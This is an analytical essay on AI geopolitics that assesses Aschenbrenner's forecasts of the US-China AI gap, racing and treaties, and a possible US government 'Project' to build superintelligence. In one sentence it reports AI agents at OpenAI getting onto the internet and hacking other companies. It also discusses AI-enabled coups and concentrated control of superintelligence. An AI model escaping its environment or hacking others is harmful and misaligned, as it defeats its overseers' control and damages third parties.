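In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), China's DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. So on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind.

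On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI's suite included private tests, so developers could not tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* describes a similar pattern across 17 tests, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

Percentages can also make a gap look small. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 was within a few points of GPT-5.5 on several mathematics exams where both models scored close to 100 percent. But on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

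The most recent estimate is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, he looked up the first day a public closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Any such figure depends partly on when companies release their models.

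The gap also varies by skill. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). The same month, British and American government testers scored K3's overall hacking ability at 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In October the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

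These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. American labs may have had better models in private for months, in which case the true gap is larger. But Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models closed, so comparisons with open-weight models may make China look further behind than it is.

### Do these gaps refute Aschenbrenner?

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a 10- to 100-fold advantage assumed that labs would guard their secrets. If security stayed poor, he expected China to steal the key methods and match American capabilities. Labs' security stayed well short of what he wanted, and the gap stayed small. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lead of two to eight months equals a factor of about 1.5 to 5, including America's advantage in chips.

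The size of the gap fits Aschenbrenner's prediction for leaky labs, but it would also fit if little had leaked and Chinese labs had caught up through distillation and their own research, as DeepSeek largely did with R1.

Comparing American companies is more informative, because they also keep secrets from one another. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, just behind newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mantell and Stewart. If the three companies are this close, ordinary commercial secrecy doesn't produce leads of years. Much stricter rules might widen the gaps, because researchers move between these companies and take ideas with them. Still, the comparison makes a hundredfold advantage look unlikely.

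Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 may be possible. In the more favourable of its two scenarios, the United States gains this lead by tightening export controls, cracking down on smuggling and offshore data centres, and stopping Chinese labs from distilling American models. In the other, it does none of this and China stays a few months behind or catches up. Aschenbrenner calls a lead of about this size healthy, though Anthropic would protect it mainly by denying China chips and access to models.

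Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly so that it can use it, for example by pausing for six months to work on safety. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer point out that the value of the lead then depends on how fast China would advance during the pause. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and its labs release nothing for six. If China continues at full speed, one month of the lead remains. If half of China's progress depends on new American models that it can distill or use for research, China advances only three months and four months of the lead remain. Stopping distillation before a pause would help show which case is closer to the truth.

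### Would China let the lead grow?

China could also respond to a growing American lead by attacking the American project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival build a system that could dominate it. It would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, as a last resort, with missile strikes on data centres. Because each side knows this, they argue, each has reason not to seek dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

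Aschenbrenner accepts much of the premise, and predicts in a footnote to *Situational Awareness* that rivals will be strongly tempted to knock out each other's data centres before one of them pulls irreversibly ahead. This is a problem for his two-year lead, because China could notice and strike while America is using that time to work on safety.

But sabotage may not deter as well as nuclear weapons do. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to stop a superintelligence before it gives its owner an overwhelming advantage. From outside, a data centre full of automated researchers may look much like one that serves customers, and copies of the weights stored elsewhere would survive a strike. The sealed, guarded sites that Aschenbrenner recommends would make sabotage even harder. They would also hide American progress, so a frightened rival might attack based on a guess about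 it.

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, fears that if Washington comes to treat AI as a weapon, Beijing will do the same and start the race that Aschenbrenner wants to win. He argues that governments often copy how their peers think about an issue instead of working out their own interests. China did not rush to edit its children's genes, although some Western enthusiasts expected it to. When He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies, he caused an uproar among Western ethicists, and China imprisoned him. Hanania would have the labs improve their security quietly.

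Improving security without talk of a race seems sensible, but Hanania underestimates how interested China already was in AI. In 2017 its government adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2022, two years before Aschenbrenner's essays, the United States restricted chip exports on national-security grounds, so China could already see that Washington considered AI a security matter. Wanting to lead in AI is not the same as running a crash programme to build superintelligence, though, and American rhetoric could still help prompt China to start one.

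### A treaty now or a deal later

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race could provoke a war, and a government that rushed could lose control of its own system. They also fear that whoever controlled such a system could undermine democracy at home.

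They conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and races only out of fear that the other will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

Whether racing is worthwhile depends on how dangerous it is. Suppose a government values dominance at 1, mutual restraint at 0, and a catastrophe at −9. If the chance of catastrophe is *r*, racing against a rival that holds back is worth (1 − *r*) − 9*r*, which is positive only if *r* is below 10 percent. Aschenbrenner thinks a healthy lead would make racing safe enough. Katzke and Futerman doubt it, partly because a rival that expected to lose might attack.

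Aschenbrenner objects to a treaty because he thinks cheating would be too easy and too rewarding. He compares AI with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built a few more gained almost nothing. If both sides had agreed to have none, a side that secretly had a handful would have held a monopoly. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be like total nuclear disarmament, because a secret project could give one side a decisive advantage within months.

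That argument depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion. If automated research produced five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a year, inspectors might have only weeks to catch a cheat. If it only doubled or tripled the earlier pace, a secret project would need years to get as far, and would have to hide its chips and electricity use throughout.

Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win, rather than negotiating a treaty between equals. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted rules on safety and the spread of weapons. He thinks China would agree because it would have no better option. But China would have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce, and it would have the strongest reason to attack just before the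 American lead became secure.

China and the United States have begun talking well before that point. In September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

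Aschenbrenner expected China to bargain seriously only once it knew it had lost, and China began talks with the United States while its models were months behind. But the two governments have announced neither limits on research nor inspections of each other's data centres, so they do not yet have an agreement that either would gain much by breaking.

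## Will the US government take charge of building AGI by 2027–28, and should it?

In early December 2026, private companies were still building the most capable American AI. The government had bought and tested their models and quarrelled with the companies, but no government plan to merge their labs or take them over had become public. Aschenbrenner could still be right, because his forecast allows The Project to begin as late as 2028.

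### The forecast

In *IV. The Project*, a part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a government takeover of AGI development to begin with a series of shocks. By 2025 or 2026, AI would beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year. A frightening demonstration would follow, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself. Finding Chinese spies in the labs might add to the alarm. Around 2026 or 2027, officials in the Pentagon and Congress would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

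He expects the rest to happen fast. The leading labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democratic allies join. Some time between late 2026 and 2028, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence follows by 2030.

Aschenbrenner's model for such a sudden reversal is Covid. In early 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP. The government responded much more slowly to the prospect of an atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, but the United States did not launch a full-scale effort until December 1941, and Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant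 of $6,000. If the alarm over AI began with Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, a response as slow as the atomic one would start The Project in August 2028, while one as fast as the Covid response would already have started it.

Aschenbrenner thinks the government's relationship with the labs will likely resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which design and build weapons under contract. He doesn't expect the army to run the labs, though he doesn't rule it out. The labs, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture. He points out that this would give private companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, describes the plan as the largest peacetime nationalisation in American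 history. That description fits the plan's scale, but not its reliance on contracts with private companies.

Aschenbrenner both predicts The Project and recommends it. He says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", but he also calls The Project the only sane option and argues that if it is inevitable, it should start early. Someone could accept the prediction and still oppose the plan.

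### The scorecard

Whether the forecast comes true depends on what counts as taking charge. A regulator can demand tests before a company releases a model, and a customer can refuse to buy one unless the company changes it, but the company still decides what to build. The government takes charge only if it decides which models the labs train and who may use them.

| Predicted | By December 2026 |
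|---|---|
| Shocking gains in ability and more than $100 billion a year in revenue (2025–26) | Happened |
| A frightening demonstration | Happened |
| Discovery of Chinese spies in the labs | Not yet |
| Alarm in Washington and debate about an AGI Manhattan Project (2026–27) | Partly |
| Labs merge or form a joint venture with the government | Not yet |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars | Not yet |
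| Democratic allies join the project | Not yet |
| Core researchers move to a secure site (late 2026 to 2028) | Not yet |

There was more than one frightening demonstration in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that after Mythos showed that a model could hack at the level of a nation state, AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet in May and hacked other companies in July. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had 170 million views (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

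President Trump told the United Nations later that month that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI, and added "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", according to Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*. Trump treats AI as a contest between nations but, contrary to what Aschenbrenner expected, has left the companies to compete in it.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI, but Congress has not created it. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, similar to Aschenbrenner's Boeing model. Harris and Harris cite the recommendation as part of a growing demand for government involvement.

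Trump invoked the Manhattan Project in the November 2025 executive order that launched the Genesis Mission. The order has the Department of Energy link federal supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI in fields such as fusion and materials, but it does not put the department in charge of the AI labs' models.

Since August 2026 the White House has also had a framework for evaluating frontier models, which it has not published. Evaluation is a form of oversight, but it would go beyond oversight if officials could use the results to stop a training run.

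The Pentagon has come closest to forcing a lab to do what it wants. In 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. This was still a dispute between a customer and a supplier over the use of a finished model. But a president could use the same law to help set up The Project, and Hegseth's threat made that less remote. Over the following weeks Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Palantir's Alex Karp talked publicly about nationalisation.

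In the autumn, the government and the companies cooperated but remained separate. Federal agencies and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, issued parallel statements urging a quick move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed five things he wants in AI legislation, and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These steps would increase supervision but leave the companies to build the models.

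Aschenbrenner expected the cost of computing to bring in Congress, but so far private investors and customers have paid for it. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. It rents about 325,000 AI chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026).

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found in May 2026 that most of his technological forecasts had held up but most of his political ones had not. In *How did Leopold do*, a forum discussion of his record, one set of grades marks his forecast of The Project as still open, which is correct until the end of 2028. A project that starts in 2027 looks unlikely, though, because merging the labs would need contracts, money and probably new laws, and nobody has publicly begun work on them.

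### What the 2026 investor letter changes

On 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner sent his fund's investors a 167-page letter. It predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026). His 2024 essays had predicted it by 2030.

The letter also dates the intermediate steps, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). The letter predicts that Claude will automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95 percent by November, and that an automated AI researcher better than any human will follow by the end of that year. Aschenbrenner concedes that he assumed the curve behind the automation dates rather than fitting it to data.

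The new dates leave little time for The Project. In the essays, the government takes charge by 2027 or 2028 and the intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029. In the letter, research at Anthropic is almost fully automated within a year. The government would have to step in within months or else do it during the explosion, which Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 would be far more chaotic.

Press accounts of the letter mention no new date for a government project. 虎嗅网 lists about fifty of Aschenbrenner's claims and cites only the 2024 essays as the source for The Project. It also criticizes him for treating a government takeover as inevitable but ignoring it when estimating how long his investments will pay off. His fund's largest private holding is Anthropic, and he expects Anthropic and OpenAI together to earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

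These bets fit the Boeing model, since defence contractors have shareholders and make profits. They fit less well with a project that moves the best researchers to a secure site and uses "every GPU we can find", because the companies would then have much less to sell.

### Who should command superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner's main argument for The Project is that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon ever made, the head of a private company should not command it. Such a person might be able to overthrow the government, and would not need employees' help, because AI would be doing most of their work. Governments at least have courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, and these checks have worked for a long time. The labs' own safeguards have a poor record. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, but within days he was back and most of the board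 was gone.

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought also worries most about concentrated power, but she thinks a single project would make it worse. When several companies have similar models, none can dictate terms to everyone else, and the government can compare what they tell it. If they merged into one project, whoever controlled it would have no domestic rival, and the government already controls the army and the police.

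Aschenbrenner's own example, officers who refuse illegal orders, strengthens her objection. Those officers can stop a president only while the president needs them. If AI systems do their work, a president may face as little resistance as the company head whose employees AI has replaced. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, develops this point. Old institutions would therefore not be enough, because the AI systems themselves would have to refuse illegal orders, and Congress and the courts would need a way to check that nobody had secretly changed them.

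Both sides could cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Aschenbrenner could say that an unelected executive should not decide how the military uses a weapon. Hadshar could reply that the company could object to mass surveillance because it was independent. Inside The Project, that objection would have to come from a contractor or an official whom the government could replace.

### Security and time for safety

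Aschenbrenner says that security alone is almost enough to justify The Project, because only the government can guard data centres against attack, vet researchers thoroughly and draw on the work of the intelligence agencies. By most outside estimates the labs are far from able to stop a determined state, so he is probably right that they need this help.

AI labs may not need to merge to get government protection. Hadshar notes that a single project would have fewer sites to protect, but would also be a more valuable target, and China might try harder to break in. Soviet spies penetrated Los Alamos despite its fences and vetting. The government could instead require several companies to accept its protection. This would leave more sites to guard, but a spy in one lab would not automatically get the others' secrets.

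A merger would help more with safety. A lab that pauses because its tests look worrying may fall behind its competitors, so Aschenbrenner wants a single authority that can decide to give up some of the American lead. Pooling the labs' chips could also increase that lead. If three labs with equal computing power combined it for a single training run, they would have three times as much as each had alone, an increase of about half an order of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, this is worth about six months.

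But the labs can gain those six months only once, and would lose them if the merger delayed research by half a year. They would also have to take the chips from paying customers and other experiments. And Hadshar warns that a merger that ended the race between American companies could intensify the race with China.

A law that required all competing labs to pause under the same conditions could give them some of the same benefit. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, when the situation might change every week. This is a good argument against writing the rules during the explosion, but a weaker one against passing a law beforehand that lets officials order a pause.

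### Could the government do it well?

Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, and he is not confident that The Project would be competent. But he thinks leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be worse. In 2024 he called The Project's competence perhaps the most important open question, and complained that hardly anyone was working on it.

One practical difficulty is hiring researchers. Some of the best would refuse to work under the security Aschenbrenner wants, including its limits on their freedom to leave, and many at American labs are foreign citizens who would struggle to get a clearance. The scientists of the original Manhattan Project accepted similar conditions during a world war. Without a war, the government would have to persuade people to join when they could earn far more elsewhere.

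As one safeguard against abuse, he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, because Congress and the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Senators would then have a say in who runs The Project, but they would not learn from the confirmation process what those officials did afterwards. Regular inspections and control over the budget would probably be stronger safeguards.

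Aschenbrenner argues that allies would provide another check, citing the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it without each other's consent. Britain consented before the United States bombed Japan. But in 1946 Congress banned the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain, and two years later Britain gave up its right to be consulted. An ally's veto is of little use if the stronger partner can cancel it after the project has succeeded. To keep their influence, the allies would need to control something The Project could not do without, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that make advanced chips.

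Aschenbrenner also promises that private companies will get to develop civilian uses once the danger has passed. Boeing built bombers for the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner, and nuclear power followed the bomb. But companies and the public already depend on AI. The Project would have to take computing power and researchers from an existing industry, and the people who lost access would have a reason to oppose it.

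### Less than a takeover

Many technologies have become vital to armies without a Manhattan Project. The forum essay *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* gives electricity, steel, explosives and computing as examples. Governments mostly buy these, and often aren't the largest customer. But Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will be more like nuclear weapons than the internet. He may be right if a lead of months can decide a war. Otherwise, a government can get what it needs by buying from several suppliers, as it does with most equipment.

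Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argue in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that a full takeover is legally and politically unlikely, partly because the AI industry is so large and so many other businesses depend on it. They expect the government instead to tighten its control step by step as its security concerns grow. It might begin with export rules and model tests, then demand security measures, and later put officials inside the companies or claim a veto over releases. It would nationalise the labs only as a last resort.

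Gradual control describes events from 2024 to 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's forecast does. The government has tested models, put pressure on a contractor and threatened to use emergency powers, while the labs have stayed separate and private. Gradual control also lets officials correct a bad rule before adding another. But if research accelerates as much as the investor letter predicts, the government may have time for only one or two of these steps. Its powers would also be spread across many agencies, with nobody clearly responsible for deciding whether a dangerous training run should go ahead.

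RAND's 2026 strategy, "Freedom of Action", starts from the view that nobody knows enough to commit to one plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it in *Import AI 473* (2026). RAND thinks the right choice depends on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people can coexist with superintelligence, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether that country can suppress its rivals' programmes. RAND wants the government to fund measures now that would be useful in many scenarios, such as tracking large concentrations of computing power, developing ways to verify agreements and preparing plans for a crisis.

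The case for the Project depends on five claims: danger is near, humans can still control the result, treaties are unreliable, a lead is decisive, and the United States can stop others from catching up. If each claim had a 70 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17 percent. They aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher, but the calculation shows the risk of building one large institution that depends on all of them.

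*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it and the country would have less reason to panic. AI 2040's *Plan A* is nearly the opposite of The Project. It would make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and delay superintelligence until 2040. This would prevent a monopoly but give away the secrets that Aschenbrenner wants to protect, so it depends on an international agreement that he thinks countries would break.

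RAND's approach is the easiest to defend while the evidence is so uncertain, and much of what it would pay for would also help The Project if the government later decided to start it. But some options will be lost if the government waits. Security against the best state hackers may take years to build, and officials cannot negotiate a merger of rival companies in a week. The government would have to decide in advance what evidence would make it act, such as an automated AI researcher or the theft of a model's weights, and give someone the legal authority to act. Clark thinks the government is not yet spending its money this way, and describes current policy as putting everything into a faster engine and nothing into seatbelts or brakes.
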